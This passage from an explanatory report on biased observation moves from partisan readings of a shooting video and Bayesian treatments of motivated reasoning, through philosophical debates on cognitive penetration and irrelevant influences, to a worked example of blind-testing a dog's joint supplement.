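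Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about the facts. YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026) reported that 67 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats thought her car had made contact with an agent. Fifty-three percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats thought she was trying to run an agent over.

In this poll, YouGov offered a random half of the respondents two short videos of the incident before asking about it, and 90 percent of that half agreed to watch. The table compares people who watched with people who received no offer.

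| Answer | Partisans, no offer | Partisans, watched | Independents, no offer | Independents, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow orders | 27% (Democrats) | 47% | 45% | 65% |
| Good did not threaten agents | 9% (Republicans) | 24% | 46% | 60% |
| Good was not trying to run an agent over | 14% (Republicans) | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| The shooting was not justified | 16% (Republicans) | 24% | 53% | 64% |

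In each row, the partisans are those whose party tended to believe the opposite. They shifted toward the unwelcome answer by about as many percentage points as independents did. If they had been dismissing what they disliked in the videos, they should have shifted less. The parties still disagreed widely afterward, but much of that disagreement must have existed before they watched the videos.

People who refused to watch may have been the most stubborn. If so, leaving them out exaggerates the effect. Among Democrats who had seen footage before the survey, the shift on whether Good followed orders was smaller, from 32 to 44 percent. It is odd that a second viewing changed anyone's answer. Perhaps people had watched carelessly the first time, or had relied more on commentators.

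Video may not settle a dispute any better than a written account. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, a note in the Yale Law Journal, describes an experiment in which some mock jurors watched police footage and others read accounts of the same incident. Their prior attitudes toward the police influenced their conclusions, and the video did not clearly reduce that influence.

### How much evidence a religious claim needs

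Psychologists have looked for similar differences between religious and nonreligious people. In *Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence When Evaluating Religious Versus Scientific Claims*, McPhetres and Zuckerman (2017) asked people how much evidence they would want before accepting that something works. Religious people wanted less evidence for prayer than for a medicine.

In *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards* (2020), Lobato and colleagues found that nonreligious people wanted more evidence for a religious claim than for a scientific one. If the religious group's answers are taken as a sign of bias, the nonreligious group's answers may be one too.

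But neither group has to be biased. Suppose each reported recovery is three times as likely if a treatment works as if it doesn't, and a person will believe in a treatment once the odds that it works reach 10 to 1. If the person starts at even odds for a new antibiotic, three recoveries are enough. If the same person puts the odds that prayer heals at 1 to 1,000, it takes nine. The difference comes entirely from the starting odds, because the person gives every recovery the same weight and requires the same final odds for both treatments. A religious person who starts with higher odds for prayer than for the antibiotic would need fewer recoveries for prayer. The two people disagree about the starting odds, so each should be able to explain where theirs came from.

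### When it is right to rate unwelcome evidence lower

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) makes the best-known case that people judge evidence unfairly. Forty-eight students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, each read about one study that found the death penalty deterred murder and another that found it didn't. The researchers swapped the methods between the two findings, so that neither side had better evidence overall. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done, and said that reading both had made them surer of their original view.

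Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, notes two weaknesses in the study. The only evidence that the students' opinions moved apart was their own reports. The students had also just stated their opinions, so they may not have wanted to admit that a one-page summary had made them less sure.

Scientists judge research in a similar way. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) tested advanced science graduate students, and then parapsychologists and skeptics who disagreed about extrasensory perception. They tended to rate a study more highly when its results agreed with what they already believed. The effect was larger for general impressions, such as the quality of the methods, than for specific points, such as whether the randomization was adequate.

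Koehler did not conclude that the scientists were being unreasonable. A result that contradicts a well-supported theory is some evidence that the study was badly run. If a student measures water boiling at 60 degrees at sea level, the teacher is right to suspect the thermometer.

Suppose a chemist with no stake in a theory is 95 percent sure it is true. Half of the studies in the field are sound and reach the right answer nine times in ten. The other half are so badly run that their results are no better than a coin toss. Before reading about a new study's methods, the chemist should put the probability that it is sound at 63 percent if it supports the theory and 22 percent if it contradicts the theory.

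The chemist should still become less sure. A contrary result has a 70 percent chance of appearing if the theory is false and a 30 percent chance if it is true, so the chemist's confidence should fall from 95 to 89 percent. A favorable result has the same weight in the other direction, so after reading one study of each kind, the chemist should be back at 95 percent.

The chemist would be wrong to use the low rating as a further reason to discount the contrary study. The rating already reflects the chemist's belief in the theory, so this would count that belief twice. The favorable study would then have a weight of about 3 and the contrary one only 1.4. After one study of each kind, the chemist's confidence would rise to almost 98 percent, although the evidence was evenly balanced.

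Koehler's argument can justify the low ratings that students in the death penalty experiment gave the study that contradicted their views, if they had good grounds for those views to begin with. It is much harder to justify becoming surer after reading equally good evidence on both sides, as the students said they did.

In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for objections to them, and then judged them weaker. Someone who looks for flaws only in the other side's arguments will find them only there, and should not take this as evidence that those arguments are worse. It is still sensible to examine a surprising claim closely, and the objections people find may be good ones.

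Kahan agrees that Bayes' rule allows people to judge evidence by their priors. They can use the rule to update their beliefs on a likelihood ratio, but not to work out the ratio itself. He imagines someone convinced that humans are not warming the planet, who reads a contrary report by the National Academy of Sciences and infers that its members must lack expertise. Such a person can reason consistently and never discover the mistake. Kahan proposes judging new evidence by standards that don't depend on the conclusion.

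He also shows that people can move further apart without anyone being biased. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of human-caused warming, so it should triple the odds for anyone who hasn't seen it before. At the start, two of the Democrats and one of the Republicans think human-caused warming is probable. The third Democrat goes from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 3 to 2, so all three Democrats now think it probable. One Republican goes from 1 to 100 to 3 to 100 and still thinks it very improbable. The other two Republicans had already read the study, so they rightly don't count it again. The difference between the number of Democrats and Republicans who think it probable has doubled from one to two, although all six people agree on how strong the evidence is.

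### Thaler's test for motivated reasoning

To find motivated reasoning, researchers need to change what people want without changing what they expect. Kahan describes an experiment that gave some people information about geoengineering, the use of technology to cool the planet, which might reduce the need for limits on emissions. People who favored free markets then rated evidence of global warming as stronger than they otherwise would have, and people wary of markets rated it as weaker. The information wasn't about whether the planet was warming, so a prior belief about warming doesn't explain the change well.

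Kahan puts the protest video in the same category because the researchers changed the protesters' cause but not the evidence. That argument is less secure, because telling viewers that they are watching an abortion protest may also change what they expect to see. People who dislike abortion protesters may sincerely think that such protesters often block doorways. They could then interpret an unclear scene to fit that expectation, as people did with the playing cards, even if they had no wish for the protesters to lose their case.

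The economist Michael Thaler found a neater way to remove expectations from the experiment. In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), he gave about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For each question, they chose a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

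Suppose a supporter of gun control guesses how much a gun law reduced homicides, and then reads that the true reduction was greater. By her own account, there was a 50 percent chance that it was greater, so True News and Fake News were equally likely to send this message. The likelihood ratio is 1, and she has learned nothing about the source. Her guess already reflects her prior, however strong, so her prior gives her no reason to trust a welcome message more than an unwelcome one.

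On nine political topics, including crime, climate change and racial discrimination, people still thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News if it favored their party's position (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger for stronger partisans. People trusted messages on neutral questions less than political messages that favored their party and more than those that didn't. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

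If average trust was about 50 percent, a 9-point gap means that trust rose to 54.5 percent for welcome messages and fell to 45.5 percent for unwelcome ones. Wanting a message to be true then had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This distortion is small for one message, but the same error repeated over ten separate messages would multiply the odds by about 6.

The messages also pushed people toward error, because on the political topics participants trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. People who have come to believe what they want to believe are usually wrong in the direction they favor, so a false message tends to be the one they welcome.

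The method depends on participants giving a guess that they believe is as likely to be too high as too low. Someone who carelessly guessed too low would have good reason to believe a message that the answer was higher. Thaler checked for this and for misunderstandings about Fake News, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results.

### Good news is not enough

People might trust any message that makes them happier. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this in two experiments with more than 1,500 people. One question was what percentage of children with a particular kind of leukemia survive at least five years. Almost everyone would like the answer to be high, but few people's political identity or reputation depends on it.

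| Kind of welcome message | Extra trust (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | -0.2 | 0.7 |
| Supports the person's party | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| The person did better than expected | 8.5 | 2.7 |

Good news about infant mortality, poverty, war deaths and similar subjects had almost no effect. In a separate survey, most people expected such news to make others happier but did not expect it to bias anyone's judgment.

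This suggests that a listener should pay more attention to a witness's commitments than to what the witness would merely like to be true. A stranger who is glad to read about a cure should probably be trusted only slightly less for being glad. But Thaler did not test people whose own child was sick, who would have a much larger personal stake in the answer.

Money can also create a stake, though its average effect may be small. In an experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), a computer drew a colored ball from one of two urns, and participants estimated the probability that it came from Urn X. They didn't know which of two setups was in use, and the same color could be evidence for Urn X in one setup and for Urn Y in the other. In some rounds, participants earned more if the computer had chosen Urn X. This raised their estimates by only 1.7 points on average.

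Most participants gave some weight to both setups, and the money raised their estimates by only 0.5 points. About 17 percent tended to adopt whichever setup fitted the ball best and ignore the other, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. A small preference can switch such a person from one explanation to the other, changing their whole conclusion. A witness who says "it might have been planes or it might have been a craft" may therefore be less open to this bias than one who settles on a craft at once, although findings about balls and urns may not apply to sightings like the lights over Phoenix.

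### Answers given out of loyalty

People sometimes give a partisan answer that they don't believe. For *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Schaffner and Luks showed Americans two unlabeled photographs just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the new administration was claiming a record crowd. One was of the crowd at that inauguration, and the other was of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Asked which photograph showed more people, 15 percent of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton voters.

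It is unlikely that so many more Trump voters than Clinton voters had trouble seeing which crowd was larger. Some probably recognized the photographs and answered in support of their side. The other 85 percent of Trump voters did not choose the partisan answer, even though the question gave them the opportunity. Schaffner and Luks asked other people which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41 percent of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters. These could be honest mistakes, because someone who believed the claim of a record crowd would naturally match Trump with the fuller picture.

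Paying people to be accurate gives them a reason to drop an answer they don't believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Apparently, many of the partisan answers had been guesses in the party's favor. But Adam Berinsky, in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), found little sign that people who endorsed political rumors were only expressing loyalty, so payment does not remove every partisan belief.

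Participants in Thaler's good-news study earned more if they stated their true beliefs, yet they still trusted messages 5.3 points more when the messages favored their party. Loyalty alone is therefore a poor explanation for his results.

The polls about Renee Good are harder to interpret. Some Republicans who said she was trying to run an agent over, and some Democrats who said she was not, may have been supporting their side rather than saying what they believed. Pollsters could not easily test this by paying for correct answers, because they have no agreed record of what she intended.

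## When to distrust your own observations

Kahan and his colleagues showed the same protest video with two different captions, so they could compare what viewers reported seeing. A viewer who saw protesters blocking a doorway could not tell from watching whether the footage would have looked different with another caption. In ordinary life we also see an event only once, with whatever beliefs we have at the time. To judge how far to trust our own eyes, we have to estimate what we would have seen if the event had not happened.

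Philosophers have mostly approached this question through invented cases, which have the advantage that the philosopher can stipulate what caused the experience.

### Jill and the two prospectors

*Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (Siegel, 2011) describes Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his face look angry to her, though other people would see a neutral expression. She doesn't know that her belief has had this effect, so she takes his face as further evidence that he is angry.

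Siegel compares this to a circle of gossip. Jill tells Jack a story, and Jack believes it but forgets where he heard it. When he later tells the story to Jill, she would be silly to count him as a second source. Something similar may have happened to some early users of microscopes, who thought that sperm cells contained tiny embryos and claimed to see them there.

Another philosopher, Peter Markie, imagined two people panning for gold (quoted in McGrath 2013, *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*). They look at the same gold nugget, and it looks like gold to both of them. One has learned to recognize gold on sight, while the other has no such skill but badly wants to find gold. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception*, the expert learned by applying a list of rules until he could "just see" that a nugget was gold.

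Both prospectors are right about this pebble, and their experiences may be alike, but they differ in how likely they would have been to see gold if the pebble had been worthless. Suppose a real nugget would look like gold to either of them 95 times in 100, while a worthless yellow pebble would look like gold to the expert 2 times in 100 and to the hopeful beginner 60 times in 100. The likelihood ratio for "it looks like gold" is then about 48 for the expert and 1.6 for the beginner.

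Jill expects to see anger and would presumably prefer not to, while the beginner wants to see gold and may not expect any. Expectation and desire can each spoil an observation. The expert's background knowledge also affects what he sees, but it improves his observation, just as training lets a radiologist see a tumor that other people would miss on an X-ray.

### Trusting appearances until there is reason for doubt

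Many philosophers think we may assume that things are as they appear unless we have a reason to doubt it. James Pryor holds this view about perception, a position called dogmatism. Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, quotes Pryor's claim that anyone who has an experience of something's being so "thereby" has immediate justification for believing it. On this view, someone who seems to see their own hands does not first have to prove that they aren't dreaming.

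Michael Huemer extends the idea to memory, intuition and awareness of one's own mind, and calls it phenomenal conservatism. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, he explains that appearances give only provisional support, which other evidence can remove in two ways. It may show that the appearance is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. Or it may show that the appearance is a poor guide, as when you learn that a red-looking object is under a red lamp. The object may still be red, but how it looks is no longer much evidence of its color.

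Huemer's main reply to people who demand more than appearances is that their demand never ends. If you needed evidence that your eyes were reliable before you could trust them, you would also need evidence that this evidence was reliable, and so on. He also argues that every belief worth taking seriously rests on how things seem to someone, so a critic who gives appearances no weight has no basis for an argument.

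Richard Swinburne applies the same idea to religion. By his "principle of credulity", if it seems to someone that a thing is present, then it probably is, unless there are special reasons for doubt. He argues that we already treat tables and lost keys this way and should treat apparent experiences of God no differently. Sanderson (2025), in *Arguments from Religious Experience*, lists the four kinds of reason that Swinburne accepts:

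- The person was in an unreliable state, for example after taking LSD.
- Similar claims in similar circumstances have turned out to be false.
- Other evidence makes it very unlikely that the thing was there.
- The thing was there but probably did not cause the experience.

Swinburne thinks these reasons do not apply to most religious experiences. The last two are almost impossible to establish in the case of God because, if God exists, he is everywhere and sustains every natural cause, including events in the brain. Swinburne therefore concludes that, provided God exists, everyone who seems to experience him really does. Even if that is right, it covers only the case in which God exists. To know how strong the evidence is, we also need to know how often people would have such experiences if God did not exist.

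Swinburne points out that most people who report religious experiences are normally reliable and have not taken drugs. But someone who is generally reliable can still be wrong often about one subject, like Laplace's witness who had bet on number 79.

Swinburne gives much less weight to experiences of God's absence than to experiences of his presence. Failing to see a table shows that there isn't one only if you have looked everywhere and would have seen it if it were there. Sanderson replies that some monks and mystics devote their lives to looking for God and never experience him. Swinburne's answer is that God may choose not to appear to everyone. This makes their failure to experience God weaker evidence against him. But the more often God chooses not to appear, the less likely any given person is to experience him even if he exists, and this weakens the evidence from people who report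 that they have.

Jäger raises a further problem, adapted from the philosopher Roger White's objection to Pryor. An experience cannot count against an explanation that predicts it. Suppose a man going on a religious retreat thinks there is a 10 percent chance that God exists, and is sure that God would appear to him there. He also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that God does not exist but he will have the same experience anyway. If he then has the experience, he should put the probability of God's existence at 10 out of 30, or one in three. Even a vivid experience cannot rule out an illusion that would have been just as vivid.

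The man's experience still more than triples his confidence, so it supports his belief, as Huemer and Swinburne would expect. But the belief remains far from probable. The same reasoning applies to Alexander and his wife at Medjugorje, where one more sighting of a spinning sun was as much evidence for an illusion as for a miracle.

### Whether Jill may believe her eyes

Siegel uses the example of Jill to challenge dogmatism, the view that an experience is enough to justify a belief when there is no reason for doubt. Before Jill meets Jack, she ought to suspend judgment about his mood. Afterward, according to dogmatism, she has good reason to think he is angry. But she has learned nothing about Jack, because her belief that he was angry produced the experience that seems to confirm it.

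A dogmatist might answer that Jill does have a reason for doubt, because she could notice that she saw just what she already believed. Siegel rejects the rule that an observation needs independent support if it matches what you believed beforehand, because we nearly always have expectations about what we will see. People who walk into a classroom expect chairs, and they don't need more evidence when they see some.

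A narrower rule would have you distrust an observation only when you suspect that you saw something *because* you believed it. Siegel thinks this would still discredit too many observations. Someone who has learned to recognize eucalyptus trees may remember that the trees looked different before and realize that the new knowledge has changed how they look, but that is no reason to doubt that they are eucalyptus trees. The rule would also miss people who cannot detect the influence, such as a performer who is unaware of being vain and sees approval on every neutral face in the audience.

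Siegel concludes that the history of an experience can weaken its support for a belief even when the person doesn't know that history. In a later book, she argues that an experience can itself be irrational if it results from something like a bad inference. In a blog post about the book, *3. Weakening the power of experience*, she admits that it is hard to make sense of an experience as the conclusion of an inference.

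Huemer maintains that Jill's belief is justified. He compares her to someone who hallucinates because of something they did earlier, without knowing that they caused it. Other defenders say that Jill is irrational but her belief isn't, or that her belief is justified but something else is wrong with it. Tucker's *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* argues that rival theories face the same difficulty.

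Much of this disagreement concerns how to evaluate Jill while she doesn't know about the influence. It matters less to someone who has learned of the influence and is deciding what to do. Huemer can agree that Jill should then give her experience less weight, because the discovery is like learning about the red lamp. A friend who already knows how Jill's mind works should discount her observation from the start.

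The more often a neutral face would look angry to Jill, the less weight she should give to Jack's looking angry. In one version of Siegel's example, Jack leaves an angry note, which gives Jill good reason to believe he is angry, and his face would then look angry to her whether it was or not. The likelihood ratio of her experience is therefore 1. She may go on believing the note, but seeing Jack adds no evidence. If every angry face but only half of neutral faces looked angry to her, the ratio would be 2. If Jack looked calm to her despite her belief, she would have no need to discount that, since her belief made him more likely to look angry.

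### If beliefs do not change what we see

Jill is fictional, and Siegel says her own examples are probably not actual cases, but many psychologists believe similar things happen all the time. Researchers have reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, that objects look closer to people who want them, and that the world looks darker to people who have been thinking about their misdeeds. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers reporting such effects since 1995 and argued that none shows convincingly that beliefs or desires change what people see.

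One test is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly long and thin. People once suggested that he had an eye defect that made the world look stretched. But his canvas would have looked stretched too, so the distortions would have canceled out and his figures would have had normal proportions.

*Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (Firestone, 2019) describes how Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to the study of misdeeds. In the original experiment, people who had thought about an unethical act rated the room as less bright. Firestone and Scholl asked people to choose a gray patch that matched the room instead. If guilt made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. People still chose darker patches, so the effect could not have been on what they saw.

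In another experiment, people holding a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower than it was. The effect vanished when the experimenters falsely told participants that the rod was for balance. Without that explanation, some people had probably guessed the experiment's purpose and answered accordingly.

Firestone and Scholl think the other reported effects also have ordinary explanations. Beliefs may influence where people look, how they judge what they see, what they remember or how they answer questions. The journal published their article with 34 commentaries, and the question is not settled.

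Even if they are right, most of what this report has said about biased witnesses still holds. Someone who sees Jack's face as neutral but judges it to be angry is as poor a witness to his mood as someone to whom it looks angry. Dinsdale could still have mistaken a boat for a monster by judging its shape too quickly. Siegel's problem also remains in a different form, because an unsupported belief can bias a snap judgment that then seems to confirm the belief.

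Whether Jill can correct her mistake alone depends on whether her belief changed how Jack's face looked to her or only how she judged it. If it changed how his face looked, a photograph of him might look angry to her too, and she would need someone else to check. If it changed only her judgment, she could look again, describe his mouth and eyebrows, and find nothing angry about them. Firestone and Scholl's argument therefore suggests that a second look can help. It is less helpful once an event is over, because they accept that beliefs affect memory.

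### Learning why you believe something

People sometimes discover a suspicious cause for one of their beliefs long after forming it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he and most of his fellow students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that he would probably have rejected if he had gone to Harvard. His choice of university had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound. Philosophers call such causes *irrelevant influences*. A religious or secular upbringing can be an irrelevant influence on how someone interprets a light in the sky.

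Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that discovering what influenced a belief creates a special problem. He thought that when such a discovery should trouble us, the reason is usually more familiar, such as that it draws attention to equally capable people who disagree. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), proposed that learning about an influence should reduce your confidence only so far as it gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rely on the belief in question.

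On Vavova's view, you need an independent reason to doubt a belief, beyond the fact that you would have believed otherwise if you had grown up elsewhere. Someone who grew up without schools might not believe in germs, but that gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that germs exist. Jill would have an independent reason if she found that she had often seen anger in people who turned out to be calm.

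You have the clearest reason to distrust a belief when its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, give the example of someone who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that they have a virus that makes everyone who catches it think so. Because their conviction isn't evidence that sunlight is dangerous, they should give up the belief unless they have other evidence for it, even though it might still be true.

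Plunkett and colleagues also tested how people respond to such discoveries. They told 173 Americans about a man named Michael, who learned that a region of his brain was active when he expressed one of his beliefs. Participants who read that activity there usually accompanies true beliefs thought Michael should become more confident, while those who read that it usually accompanies false ones thought he should become less confident. Both answers make sense, but a third group read only that the region was active for beliefs on that subject, which is no evidence either way, and they also tended to think Michael should become more confident.

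In later experiments, people treated a normally functioning brain as a sign that a belief was true. That is a poor test for the errors discussed here. Jill's brain may be healthy, and so were the brains of the students who saw more panting in cattle when they thought the weather was hot.

### Seeing bias in other people

Evidence of bias often applies to us as well as to our opponents. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne examined the habit of dismissing people who disagree with us by attributing their views to bias. To do this fairly, we need some reason to think they are more biased than we are. A skeptic who says that a pilgrim saw the sun spin because she wanted to should also ask whether their own wishes affected what they saw.

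Introspection is a poor way to tell whether you are biased. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reviews studies in which people denied that common biases such as wishful thinking affected them. Even people who admitted past bias denied that their current beliefs were biased. Psychologists call this the *bias blind spot*. If biased and unbiased people both feel objective, then feeling objective is little evidence that you are, because its likelihood ratio is near 1.

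A serious practical objection to any rule for discounting biased observations is that people may apply it to everyone except themselves. A rule that tells them to search their own minds for bias will probably fail. They need external evidence they can check, such as how often people with their commitment have been wrong.

Cusimano and Lombrozo found an exception to the blind spot, in that some people knowingly held beliefs they considered morally good but poorly supported. They asked 122 people about nine claims, including whether God exists and whether people have free will, and then ran a similar study with 225 others and different claims. People were more likely to hold a belief, and to feel justified in holding it, if they thought it was morally good to believe, even after the researchers controlled for how much evidence people thought they had.

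In three further studies, the researchers gave people moral reasons to favor a conclusion, such as that the alternative would be disrespectful to someone. People swayed by these reasons tended to recognize the effect, and they thought they had reasoned as they should. Only one of the studies tested whether people attributed more of this moral bias to others than to themselves, and it found that they did not.

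These results complicate Kunda's account, in which people believe what they want only if they can feel objective about it. They also mean that pointing out a bias will not always correct it. A mother who says her son didn't look drunk may agree that she is biased and see nothing wrong with that, because she thinks she owes him the benefit of the doubt. She may be right about what she owes him, but her loyalty does not make him more likely to have been sober, so anyone relying on her report should still discount it. Unlike Jill, she can tell them about the bias.

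The studies concerned beliefs, not things people had just seen, so they don't show how often anyone knowingly sees what they feel they should. This attitude also seems only weakly linked to holding strange beliefs. Irwin, Dagnall and Drinkwater (2022), in *The Ethics of Belief in Paranormal Phenomena*, reviewed research on whether believers in the paranormal care less about basing beliefs on evidence. The strongest correlation they cite from direct questions about this is −0.22, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between people.

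### How far self-distrust should spread

If people are so bad at detecting their own biases, it may seem that they can't distrust just one observation. Someone who doubts what they saw might also have to doubt their memory of past mistakes, and then their judgment that those were mistakes. Huemer's argument about endless demands for evidence applies here too.

Vavova's requirement of a positive reason prevents most of this. Bias is always possible, so doubting one observation more than another takes something more specific, such as a record of past errors, which usually concerns a narrow subject. Jill's mistakes about angry faces are a reason to doubt her reading of Jack's mood, but not to doubt that Jack was in the room or wearing a hat.

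A discount can also go no further than giving an observation no weight. Someone who decides that their sighting of a ghost is worthless loses one piece of evidence but keeps everything else they know about the house. This is why Jill could still believe Jack's angry note after discounting how his face looked to her.

The objection is stronger when the same influence affects the observation, the prior and the means of checking. The person with the sunlight virus may misread a medical textbook as well as their own sunburn. A member of a small religious or political group may have learned from the same few people what to expect, how to recognize it and whom to ask about it. Someone in that position can reasonably become less sure of many things. The best remedy is a source outside that influence, such as a camera, a measurement or an outsider.

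### A procedure for your own observations

Checking an observation takes time, so it makes sense mainly for observations you intend to rely on later. Someone who thinks they have seen a child fall into a river should run to help and consider afterward whether expectation affected what they saw.

Suppose Anna has spent a lot of money on a joint supplement for her old, arthritic dog. Two weeks after starting it, the dog climbs the stairs one evening without stopping. Anna had hoped for and expected this, and she concludes that the supplement works.

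**How likely would you be to have this experience if the event had not happened?** Here, the event is the supplement helping. The dog did climb the stairs, but arthritis has good and bad days. If the dog climbed easily on three evenings in ten before the supplement, the chance of at least one easy climb in 14 evenings would be over 99 percent even if the supplement did nothing. The likelihood ratio of seeing one is therefore almost exactly 1. Anna may not have noticed any easy climbs before, but she started watching the stairs only after she bought the supplement. She also bought it after an especially bad week, when some improvement was likely anyway.

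**Other people who share your commitment can provide evidence about your own bias.** Anna can't easily measure her own tendency to see improvement, but she can find out how often other hopeful owners see it when there is no real treatment. A trial in which some dogs received a dummy pill would be more useful for this than reviews by satisfied customers, because people whose dogs got no better may have stopped buying the product and written nothing. If half the owners in the dummy-pill group said their dogs had improved, the same report from an owner like Anna would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2. She may feel more careful than those owners, but they probably felt careful too. To claim an exception, she should be able to name something she did that would prevent this error.

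**Observers should record before interpreting.** Anna should write "climbed 13 stairs, no pauses" instead of "much better tonight", and decide in advance what will count as an easy climb. She needs to record every evening, as Pius XII recorded the days when the sun only dazzled him. A film is better because other people can judge it later. Someone who sees a strange light only once can still write down its color, direction and duration before talking to anyone or looking up what it might have been.

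**Someone who expects the opposite can help you check.** Anna's brother thinks the supplement is a waste of money. He points out that warmer weather might have eased the dog's joints, so comparing this month with last month would prove little. They agree to film the stairs for eight weeks. Anna's partner switches between the supplement and a similar-looking treat every two weeks, using a coin toss to decide which comes first, and tells neither of them which the dog is getting. Anna and her brother then separately count the easy climbs in films with the dates removed. This simple form of blinding keeps both their expectations out of the count.

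Suppose they both count 10 easy climbs in the 28 evenings with the supplement and 9 in the 28 without it. A small benefit could easily go unnoticed in so few evenings, and the supplement's effects might last from one fortnight into the next, so her brother can't say that it does nothing. But Anna no longer has much reason to think that it helped the dog up the stairs. If they had both counted 22 and 9, her brother would have had a good reason to change his mind, and she could have repeated the test to make sure.
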